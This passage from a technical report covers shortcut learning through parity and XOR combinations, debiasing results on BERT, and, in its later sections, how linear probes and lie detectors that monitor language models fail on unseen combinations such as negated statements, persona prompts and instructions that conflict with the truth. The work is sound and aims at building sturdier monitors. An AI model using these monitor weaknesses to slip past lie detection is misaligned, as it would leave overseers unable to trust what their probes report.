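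The same researchers extended this idea in 2023. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, write a function as a sum of parities and arrange the terms in the most favourable order. The function's leap is the largest number of new features that any term adds. The staircase above has leap 1 and the parity of three has leap 3. They conjecture that a network shown a new example at every step needs about

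d^max(leap − 1, 1)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. They prove a version of this for some functions of normally distributed inputs, but for yes-or-no features it remains a conjecture.

In one simulation with 100 features, the target was the sum of x₁ and the parities of the first 5, 9 and 14 features. The network learned the terms one after another, with a plateau before each. It could learn the parity of 14 features because each term added at most five new features to the previous one.

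The label in the conjunction table at the beginning of the report has separate terms for A, B and the pair, so its leap is 1. The label in the parity table has only the pair term, so its leap is 2. A conjunction of any number of evenly split, independent features has leap 1, because every smaller group of its features also correlates with the label.

Balancing removes the lower steps of a staircase. After k-way balance, no parity of up to k features correlates with the label, so whatever still predicts it has a leap of at least k + 1. The conjecture then gives these numbers for 1,000 features:

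| Balanced up to | Smallest possible leap | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1,000 |
| Single features | 2 | 1,000 |
| Pairs | 3 | 1 million |
| Triples | 4 | 1 billion |

If this is right, balancing single features does little to stop a network from finding a predictive pair, and the search becomes much longer only when pairs are balanced. Training on a dataset also reuses examples, and Abbe and colleagues conjecture that this lowers the number of examples needed to about d^(leap/2), or roughly 32,000 for a leap of 3.

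The table assumes that features are independent and evenly split. When the split is uneven, a parity usually correlates somewhat with single features, as in the toy grammar of negated reviews, and this correlation lowers its leap.

Balancing every group of features also removes the lower-order correlations that help a network learn the task. If sentiment depends on "not" and "good" together, balancing each word separately means the network has to learn a parity of the two. A spurious pair such as "pizza" and "Friday" then has the same leap, because the network must also learn both words together. To make the shortcut harder to learn than the task, a curator has to balance the irrelevant features but keep the legitimate correlations that help the network learn the task.

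A shortcut can sometimes help a network learn the task. Chou and Hoang's transformers more often learned to tell whether a sum was odd when the parity of the largest number usually agreed with the answer. That parity is one term in the sum's parity, so its correlation with the label may have worked like the first term of a staircase.

### An easy shortcut beside an XOR task

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar analyse a network that could learn either a parity or a simpler shortcut. Each example has d features, and the label is + when exactly one of the first two is present. The third feature is the shortcut, which indicates the wrong label in a fraction λ of examples. Each remaining feature is present at random with probability 1/2. Examples where the shortcut is right form the majority group, and the others form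 the minority group.

The network has two layers, and both learn at once from fresh batches of examples. Without the shortcut, an earlier proof by Margalit Glasgow shows that such a network learns the XOR task from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training with the shortcut into three phases:

- **Alignment.** In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output.
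- **Shortcut growth.** The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but the constant push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network predicts almost entirely from the shortcut.
- **Suppression.** For most of training, the network is confident and correct on the majority group, so those examples produce little gradient. The minority group is too small to make up for it, and the XOR weights hardly grow.

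Their main theorem covers a shortcut that becomes nearly perfect as d grows, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d. After as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group, where the shortcut is always wrong.

The theorem describes the network at a particular point in training and doesn't rule out that the network learns XOR later. The condition on λ has no stated constants, so a curator can't use it to check whether a shortcut that fails in, for example, 2% of examples is strong enough to meet it.

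If λ stays fixed as d grows, the proof still shows that the network learns the shortcut first, but the later stages of training are less certain. In simulations with 100 features and ten neurons, several neurons learned the XOR task around step 500 when λ was large enough. The shortcut weights shrank but didn't disappear, and separate neurons handled the shortcut and the task.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified model of a single neuron. The shortcut weight settles where its contribution to the prediction equals log((1 − λ)/λ), the same measure of strength that Alavi uses. The XOR weight then grows at the rate

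R = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

until it overtakes. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, this takes about 13 units of training time when the shortcut fails in 10% of examples, 59 when it fails in 1%, and 404 when it fails in 0.1%. (One unit is 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate.) In this model a strong shortcut delays the task but never blocks it permanently. The model ignores interactions between neurons, so LaBonte and Muthukumar treat it as preliminary evidence.

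### When the shortcut is also a combination

Any shortcut that remains after each feature is balanced on its own has an order of at least two. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied such shortcuts using a task and a shortcut that were both parity functions or both staircase functions, of any chosen order. The task and the shortcut use separate features. The task always determines the label, and the shortcut agrees with the label in a chosen share of examples. The main experiments used a two-layer network with 100 neurons and an unlimited supply of examples.

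The network learned the task later when the shortcut was simpler, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the task caused a substantial delay. How often the shortcut agreed with the label made little difference up to about 80%. Above that, the time needed to learn the task rose sharply, though the network eventually learned it perfectly even at 99% agreement.

With a limited dataset, a network may never learn a combination that it would otherwise learn late. When Qiu and colleagues trained networks on a fixed set of 20,000 examples of the parity task, in many runs the network never learned it well, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights.

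Part of the delay has a simple explanation. Suppose the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible and nothing else, and the shortcut fails in a share λ of examples. The network then assigns probability λ to the wrong label when the shortcut is right, and 1 − λ when it is wrong. These errors determine how strongly each example affects the weights, so both groups together contribute

(1 − λ)·λ + λ·(1 − λ) = 2λ(1 − λ)

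compared with 1/2 if there were no shortcut. Qiu and colleagues prove, under these assumptions, that the gradient towards the task shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal size. For a 95/5 split this is 19%, the same fraction of the data that remains effective when a curator reweights that split to 50/50.

To test whether a network forgets the shortcut, researchers retrained its last layer to predict the shortcut from the network's internal representation. With a shortcut of order 4 and a task of order 10, the shortcut became harder to recover over time when it agreed with the label about 60% of the time. When agreement was high, the shortcut stayed easy to recover, even after long training and with a penalty on large weights.

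The loss function helps explain this. While the network has learned only the shortcut, the shortcut's best contribution is log((1 − λ)/λ). Qiu and colleagues write that this falls to zero as the network becomes fully confident about the task, but minimising the loss they give halves it instead. At 90% agreement, the contribution falls from 2.2 to 1.1. At 60%, it starts small and falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

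The networks mostly used different neurons for the shortcut and the task, which makes the last layer a good place to intervene. In the parity experiment, retraining the last layer on balanced data reduced the average weight on shortcut neurons from 0.97 to 0.01, while the weight on task neurons fell only from 1.53 to 0.57. However, this method requires knowing the shortcut in order to balance the data.

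Methods that don't require this knowledge can fail when the shortcut is itself complex. JTT assumes that an early version of the network relies on the shortcut, so that its mistakes reveal the minority group. With staircases of order 10 and 14, the network learned parts of both at the same time. JTT and a similar method picked out examples that overlapped poorly with the real minority group, and worst-group accuracy after retraining was only 42%.

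*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) finds another reason why shortcuts persist. Linear networks trained on clustered data learn the directions of large clusters first, and those directions keep more influence after training if the examples within clusters vary.

Suppose two clusters where the shortcut works each hold 47.5% of the examples, and two clusters of exceptions each hold 2.5%. If the cluster centres are one unit from the origin and at right angles to each other, and the variance within clusters is 1, their formula gives the large clusters 13 times as much weight as the small ones. With a variance of 0.01, the ratio is only 1.4. Linear networks can't compute a parity, but the result could apply to a combination that an earlier layer has turned into a single number. Lim and colleagues report similar preferences in ResNet-18, a small image network.

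### Which residual combinations are dangerous?

These results suggest comparing a residual combination with the task, since the same pair could be easy next to one task and hard next to another:

| Residual combination | Likely outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Much simpler than the task and almost never wrong | The network relies on it and fails on the exceptions | Proved for a single-feature shortcut beside an XOR task |
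| Simpler, but wrong in a steady share of examples | The network learns it first and the task later, and keeps both | The order is proved for the same case; the rest comes from simulations |
| About as complex as the task | The network learns both together, and the task more slowly | Simulations with staircases |
| Harder than the task | The network mostly ignores it | An inference from the starting gradients and the leap conjecture |

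Under Qiu and colleagues' formula for the starting gradients, a shortcut that agrees with the label in a share p of examples has 2p − 1 times the gradient of a perfect predictor of the same order. Suppose there are 101 features. If the task is a parity of four and a spurious pair agrees with the label only 60% of the time, the pair's gradient is still about 20 times larger than the task's. If the task is instead a parity of two and a spurious parity of four agrees 95% of the time, the shortcut's gradient is about 110 times smaller than the task's.

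When the task is complex, even a weakly predictive pair is worth checking. When the task is simple, a curator can probably ignore high-order parities, including the perfectly predictive triples that an orthogonal array leaves behind. But the gradient at the start of training doesn't determine how training ends. A network gains little from learning a harder combination if learning the task leaves few errors to correct. If the labels are noisy or the network can't learn the task, learning the combination may be the best remaining way to reduce the loss.

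### Debiasing that strengthened a hidden combination

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested what a network relies on when training discourages a known shortcut. They built six tasks, three with pairs of number sequences and three with pairs of sentences. In each task they planted a known cue (a single number or word) and a hidden cue (a match between the two sequences).

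In the lexical task, for example, "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails "What the group hate most is the illness" because the last words are synonyms. Replacing "hate" with "like" signalled entailment, and replacing it with "love" signalled the opposite. For the hidden cue, each sentence began with "What we think" or "What we believe", and the two openings matched for entailments and differed otherwise. If both openings are equally common, this cue is a parity of two features, and neither sentence's opening predicts the label alone.

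They trained BERT normally and with three debiasing methods aimed only at the known cue. Reweighting and product of experts both reduce the influence of examples that the cue makes easy. Confidence regularisation trains the network to be less certain about them. The table shows how often the network's prediction matched the hidden cue, where 50% means no reliance on that cue. The last column gives the normally trained network's accuracy on examples without either cue.

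| Task | Normal training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 53% | 59% | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| Sum of numbers | 61% | 90% | 63% | 56% | 83% |
| Factorisation | 69% | 100% | 99% | 76% | 50% |
| Lexical inference | 75% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 68% |
| Logical inference | 64% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 100% |
| Commonsense inference | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65% | 50% |

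Normally trained BERT followed the known cue 85 to 99% of the time, far more often than the hidden one. Reweighting reduced this to about 50% on every task, so someone testing only the known cue would have concluded that it worked. But reweighting and product of experts each increased reliance on the hidden cue on all six tasks. Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent, although confidence regularisation produced it on only three tasks.

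The switch was most complete on factorisation and commonsense inference, which BERT couldn't learn. Removing the hidden cue from these datasets left accuracy near 50% with every debiasing method. On the greater-number task without a hidden cue, reweighting raised accuracy from 87% to 96% because the network could learn the task.

The most worrying case is logical inference, where reweighted BERT was correct on 99.7% of examples without cues, but its predictions matched the hidden cue in 90% of examples that had one. If the cue was right in half of those examples, as the design intends, BERT must have been wrong on at least 80% of the examples where it was misleading. High accuracy on examples without a cue therefore doesn't show that a network would ignore the cue when it is present.

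These cues were artificially clean, and each dataset had only two. Still, BERT learned the matching rule from the commonsense dataset's 2,080 training examples. In another experiment, on lexical inference, adding wrong labels made BERT rely more on the hidden cue after reweighting or product of experts. This fits the idea that BERT uses that cue when the labels don't follow from the task. With normal training or confidence regularisation, the wrong labels made it rely more on the known cue instead. DeBERTa-large, a stronger language model of the time, behaved much like BERT on the sentence tasks.

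### Pretrained models

The theory above assumes networks start from random weights. Pretraining can change which combinations are simple, because a model may already represent "these two phrases match" as a single number. The last layer could then learn the parity directly. Pretraining can make the task itself easier in the same way.

Qiu and colleagues saw this benefit in image networks. On the Dominoes images, a network pretrained on ImageNet relied less on the shortcut than one trained from scratch. This held for both simple and complex shortcuts, across a range of strengths. On Waterbirds, the network trained from scratch didn't learn to recognise the birds at all.

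Language models can also learn spurious correlations in pretraining, and balancing the fine-tuning data can't remove them. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, attribute some of the models' failures on unfamiliar questions to these correlations. Their method first estimates the events in a question, then intervenes on them. Trained this way on only 100 examples, models with about 3 billion parameters outperformed ordinary fine-tuning and larger models on two tests of causal and logical reasoning.

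*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four bias-reduction methods to ten large language models and measured stereotypes about gender, profession, religion and race. Reducing one kind of stereotype often worsened another, and most runs also made the model significantly worse overall. This resembles BERT's switch to the hidden cue, but the methods acted on already trained models or their prompts, so the cause may be different.

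In *Beyond Spurious Signals*, Wu, Huang and Wu (2025) study sarcasm detection and sentiment analysis with models that take both text and images. They report that correcting for misleading context in both inputs worked better than correcting for it in only one. Sarcasm often depends on a mismatch between a caption and its picture, so the task can resemble a parity. The improvement could come from removing a separate shortcut in each input, so it doesn't show that the models had learned a shortcut combining the two.

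## Residual combinations in probes and classifiers that monitor language models

Combinations that a pretrained model already represents are a particular concern for monitors, which are classifiers used to detect lying or other unwanted behaviour in a language model. Developers often train these monitors on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

The simplest monitor of this kind is a linear probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define one for deciding whether a statement is true. Let h be the activations at one layer of the model after the statement's final full stop, minus their average over the training set. The probe is

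p(true | h) = σ(w · h)

where w · h is a weighted sum of the activations and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a probability. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations. If such a probe is accurate, the model is said to represent truth linearly.

Like the linear classifiers in AFLite, a linear probe can detect the XOR of two features only if the model has already computed the XOR or something close to it.

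### Directions for XOR

According to *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025), Sam Marks observed in 2024 that language models commonly have directions for the XOR of two features, and argued that these directions should stop linear probes from generalising. The strongest form of the claim is that a model that represents two features linearly also represents their XOR, whether or not the XOR is useful.

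The main experiment used 3,000 statements about cities, half of them containing "not", with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. There is no obvious reason for LLaMA-2-13B to compute whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present (their XOR). If it represented only whether each word was present, the best linear probe for the XOR would be right for three of the four combinations, or 75% of the time. But probes for the XORs in this and similar experiments, including one that used the words "true" and "banana" after randomly generated text, had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out examples.

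With the model's weights shuffled, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but a probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75% accuracy, so the XOR direction seems to come from training.

Other attempts had mixed results. With a different model and Amazon reviews, probes for a name and for the review's sentiment were over 90% accurate, but probes for the XOR of the two were at most 75% accurate. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, a probe for an XOR exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer. Models therefore seem to represent many XORs linearly, but probably not all of them.

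### What happens when a feature first appears

Suppose someone trains a probe to detect feature a on data where feature b is always absent:

| a | b | a XOR b | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | no |

Feature b is absent from the training data, so a and a XOR b are identical there, but they take opposite values when b is present. Because b never varies in training, it doesn't correlate with anything there, and counting labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

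The probe doesn't have to choose between the two. Let s be the distance that a moves the activations from their midpoint, and t the distance that a XOR b moves them. If the directions are at right angles and the noise is equal in all directions, the best probe on the training data weights each direction in proportion to its distance. The separation between examples with and without a is then proportional to

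s² + t² when b is absent

s² − t² when b is present

If s and t are equal, the probe does no better than chance once b appears. If t is half of s (with s = 1), the separation only shrinks from 1.25 to 0.75. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, this lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 91.0%. Without the XOR direction, accuracy would be 97.7% whether or not b appears.

The same calculation works for many features. If m features are absent in training, each has an XOR with a of size t, and j of them later appear, the separation is proportional to

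s² + (m − 2j)t²

For 50 features with t = 0.2, the separation is 3 in training, 2.2 after ten features appear, and slightly below zero after 38. This fits the usual experience that probes get worse gradually as test data become less like the training data.

### Counting the XORs

A target feature *a* can form an XOR with any group of unwanted attributes, and m attributes have 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty groups. Ten attributes give 1,023 XORs, 20 give 1,048,575, and 100 give about 10³⁰. If all the attributes are absent in training, each of these XORs equals *a* on every training example.

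Adding examples to counter each XOR separately is therefore impractical. An XOR of a with a group of attributes agrees with a exactly when an even number of those attributes are present. To make every XOR uninformative, a curator would need all 2ᵐ combinations of the m attributes to be equally common, both with a and without it. For 20 attributes, this means collecting examples of more than two million combinations.

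The random designs and orthogonal arrays described earlier can balance many of these XORs, at least approximately, with far less data. But they cover only attributes that someone has listed and can set. A language model represents many others, and each one that stays constant in training adds its own XORs.

### Are these directions strong enough to matter?

The main reply in discussion of the original experiments was that XOR directions are probably too weak to do much harm, and there was some evidence for this. Directions of large variation in the activations separated "Alice" from "Bob" and statements with "not" from those without, while the XOR of these two features appeared only in directions of smaller variation. Truth probes trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" also worked on those beginning with "Bob:".

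XORs could be weak because models compute them by accident. Several parts of a network may help represent both a and b, so the network's representation of a changes slightly when b is present. In the algebra used earlier for labels, this adds a c₃AB term to the activations, which a probe can detect. Another suggestion was that models compute many combinations early because later layers might use them. Either way, XORs of many features would probably be weaker or rarer than XORs of two, so a model doesn't necessarily contain all 2ᵐ − 1 combinations.

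Newgas supports the accidental explanation with a small network trained to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, three of which are present at a time. The network spreads each computation over all its neurons, so a linear readout can recover any Boolean function of two inputs, including XOR, although nobody trained the network to compute XOR.

In Newgas's example, reading out an XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large as reading out a single input. Training usually penalises large weights, so Newgas expects a probe to favour the single input. The preference may reverse for some network settings and a different penalty.

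The example also shows what a probe would do with a mixture of the two. Suppose it is trained to detect the first input from Newgas's activations when the second is always absent, and points along the difference between the two classes. Its score is 0 without the first input and 0.025 with it, so the threshold is 0.0125. When the second input is present, the scores become 0.0025 and 0.020. The gap is 30% smaller, but the probe still classifies both cases correctly. This calculation leaves out the noise from the other 98 inputs, which would cause more errors when the gap is smaller.

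### Truth and negation

One XOR can reverse a probe's rankings almost completely. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements but ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

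Those early probes had learned truth XOR negation, which is equivalent to whether the city is in the country. For example, "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true and negated, so the XOR is false, matching the fact that Paris is not in Australia. A model needs this information before it can take the "not" into account, so this XOR is useful rather than arbitrary.

The formula above fits these results fairly well. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the direction that doesn't reverse explained about 10%. With s² = 0.10 and t² = 0.38, the formula gives a negative separation. At layer 12, each direction explained about 33%, and in later layers the one that doesn't reverse explained more. The layer a probe is trained on can therefore determine whether it learns the feature or the combination.

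More flexible probes wouldn't necessarily help. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes polynomial probes, which add products of activations to a linear probe and can compete with small neural networks on large safety datasets. Such a probe could compute an XOR even if no direction in the model represented it. But if the training data contained no negated statements, there would be no more reason to expect a polynomial probe to track truth than to expect a linear probe to.

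### Lie detectors

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception. They built three datasets in which the true answer goes with the opposite of some other property that usually accompanies truth:

- **Compliance.** The model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer breaks this rule and the wrong one follows it.
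- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer more likely.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false but may or may not say so.

All eight probes failed at least one test. Many had apparently learned a property that correlated with truth in their training data.

Two of these properties, compliance with an instruction and agreement with a persona, can also be understood as XORs, though they look like single features. A true answer complies with an instruction unless the instruction can be followed only by giving a wrong answer, in which case only a false answer does. Compliance is then truth XOR "the instruction conflicts with the truth", and it is identical to truth in training data without such conflicts. Similarly, agreement with a persona is truth XOR "the persona is wrong", at least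 for yes-or-no questions.

The paper's remedy fits this reading. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, which supply the missing combinations. The new probe passed all three tests and separated true answers from false ones better than the earlier probes did.

They also collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther. The system prompt alone was enough to tell which answers were false. When they removed this cue by placing true and false answers after the same persona prompt, many probes that had seemed to work failed.

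In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the choice of instruction pair used to create the training data explained 70.6% of the variation in deception probes' performance. Natarajan and colleagues recommend separate probes for different kinds of deception. This narrows each probe's task, but a narrower training set may also leave more attributes constant.

### Combinations of concepts missing from training

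A linear probe can fail on new combinations of concepts even if the model computes no XORs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) studies superposition, where a model stores more concepts than it has activations, so the directions for different concepts overlap. A probe for one concept can learn to cancel interference from the concepts that accompany it in training, but this may fail when the concept appears with different ones.

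A nonlinear method would need an estimated 920 activations to recover a million concepts when 100 are active at once, and a linear method would need about 20,000. A typical model has 4,096 activations per layer. The estimates leave out unknown constants, so the gap between them is more informative than the exact numbers.

One experiment tested probes on new combinations of concepts, using artificial data. For example, the first concept appears with the second and the second with the third in training, but the first and third never appear together. The probe then has to detect the first concept when it appears with the third. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes were 83% accurate on such combinations. A method that learned the concept directions and then searched for a small set of active concepts in each example reached 92%, and the same search with the true directions reached about 97%.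 With thousands of concepts, the learned directions were poor and the method was less accurate than linear probes.

Sparse autoencoders, which use a fixed network instead of a new search for each example, had no consistent advantage over linear probes. The abstract in the conference proceedings attributes their failures mainly to the fixed network. The full paper instead identifies the learned directions as the limiting factor, because running a new search for each example with the same directions didn't close the gap.

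On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the search method did only slightly better than linear probes, scoring 95.8% against 95.6%. But those tests didn't withhold any combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in ordinary text, so the 9-point advantage has been shown only on artificial data.

### Which of two features wins?

A 2026 experiment on feature strength measured what classifiers learn when two features are completely confounded. For example, one class was code with Spanish text and the other was English prose. The researchers then tested the trained classifier on Spanish prose and English code to see whether it followed the language or the presence of code.

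The experiments used 37 features, from writing in capitals to lying, from which 663 pairs could be built. Training on each pair both ways round (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose) gave 1,326 contests. Each contest involved training both linear probes and fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

The researchers gave each feature a strength, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicted how clearly one feature would win. When they left out a pair and predicted its result from the other pairs, they named the right winner in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. Language was among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest, although harmfulness was more competitive in a 27-billion-parameter model.

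For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it moved the average activations. As with a and a XOR b, the stronger feature wins by a margin of roughly the difference between two squared distances. The argument that XOR directions are too weak to matter is less reassuring for lie detectors, because if lying moves the activations only a little, even a weak XOR direction could be comparatively strong.

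The contests measure competition between single features and don't test combinations of them. When the training data contain only Spanish code and English prose, the XOR of "Spanish" and "code" is always false, so no classifier could use it to separate the classes.

A follow-up comes closer by adding a third cell, labeled by the weaker feature, and holding out the fourth. For example, if the weaker feature is code and the third cell is English code, the data fit both "code" and "code or Spanish", which disagree only on Spanish prose, the held-out cell. Classifiers handled the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. The failures occurred mainly when the other feature was much stronger, and mostly involved behaviours such as lying.

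AI tools carried out most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but they give the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct. They are most concerned about the generated data.

### Building training data for a monitor

These results support varying attributes together rather than one at a time. Suppose a lie detector should work whether or not a statement is negated, comes from a persona, follows an instruction to answer wrongly, or is in Spanish. Starting from plain statements and changing one attribute at a time gives five conditions. If they are equally common, the XOR of truth with any one attribute agrees with truth in 80% of examples. Using all 16 combinations of the attributes equally often reduces this agreement to 50%, and the same is true for the XOR of truth with several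 attributes.

Testing should hold out whole cells. A random split puts examples from every training cell into the test set, so it can't show how a monitor performs on a cell missing from training. Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes would have passed a random-split test on affirmative statements. A developer could instead leave negated statements from personas out of training, keep other negated statements and affirmative statements from personas, and test on the omitted combination. After repeating this with other cells, the developer can train the final monitor on all the cells.

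Filling a missing cell may not take many examples. In the feature-strength experiment, the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the training set. Making the weaker feature more obvious helped much less. Even when every sentence was an outrageous lie, probes hardly changed which feature they followed.

Naming the intended feature in the prompt also helps fine-tuned monitors, for example by asking the model to classify texts by whether they contain false claims. This usually moved the classifier towards the named feature, and in the 27-billion-parameter model it worked even for lying. It barely affected the probes, so their training data has to separate the features.
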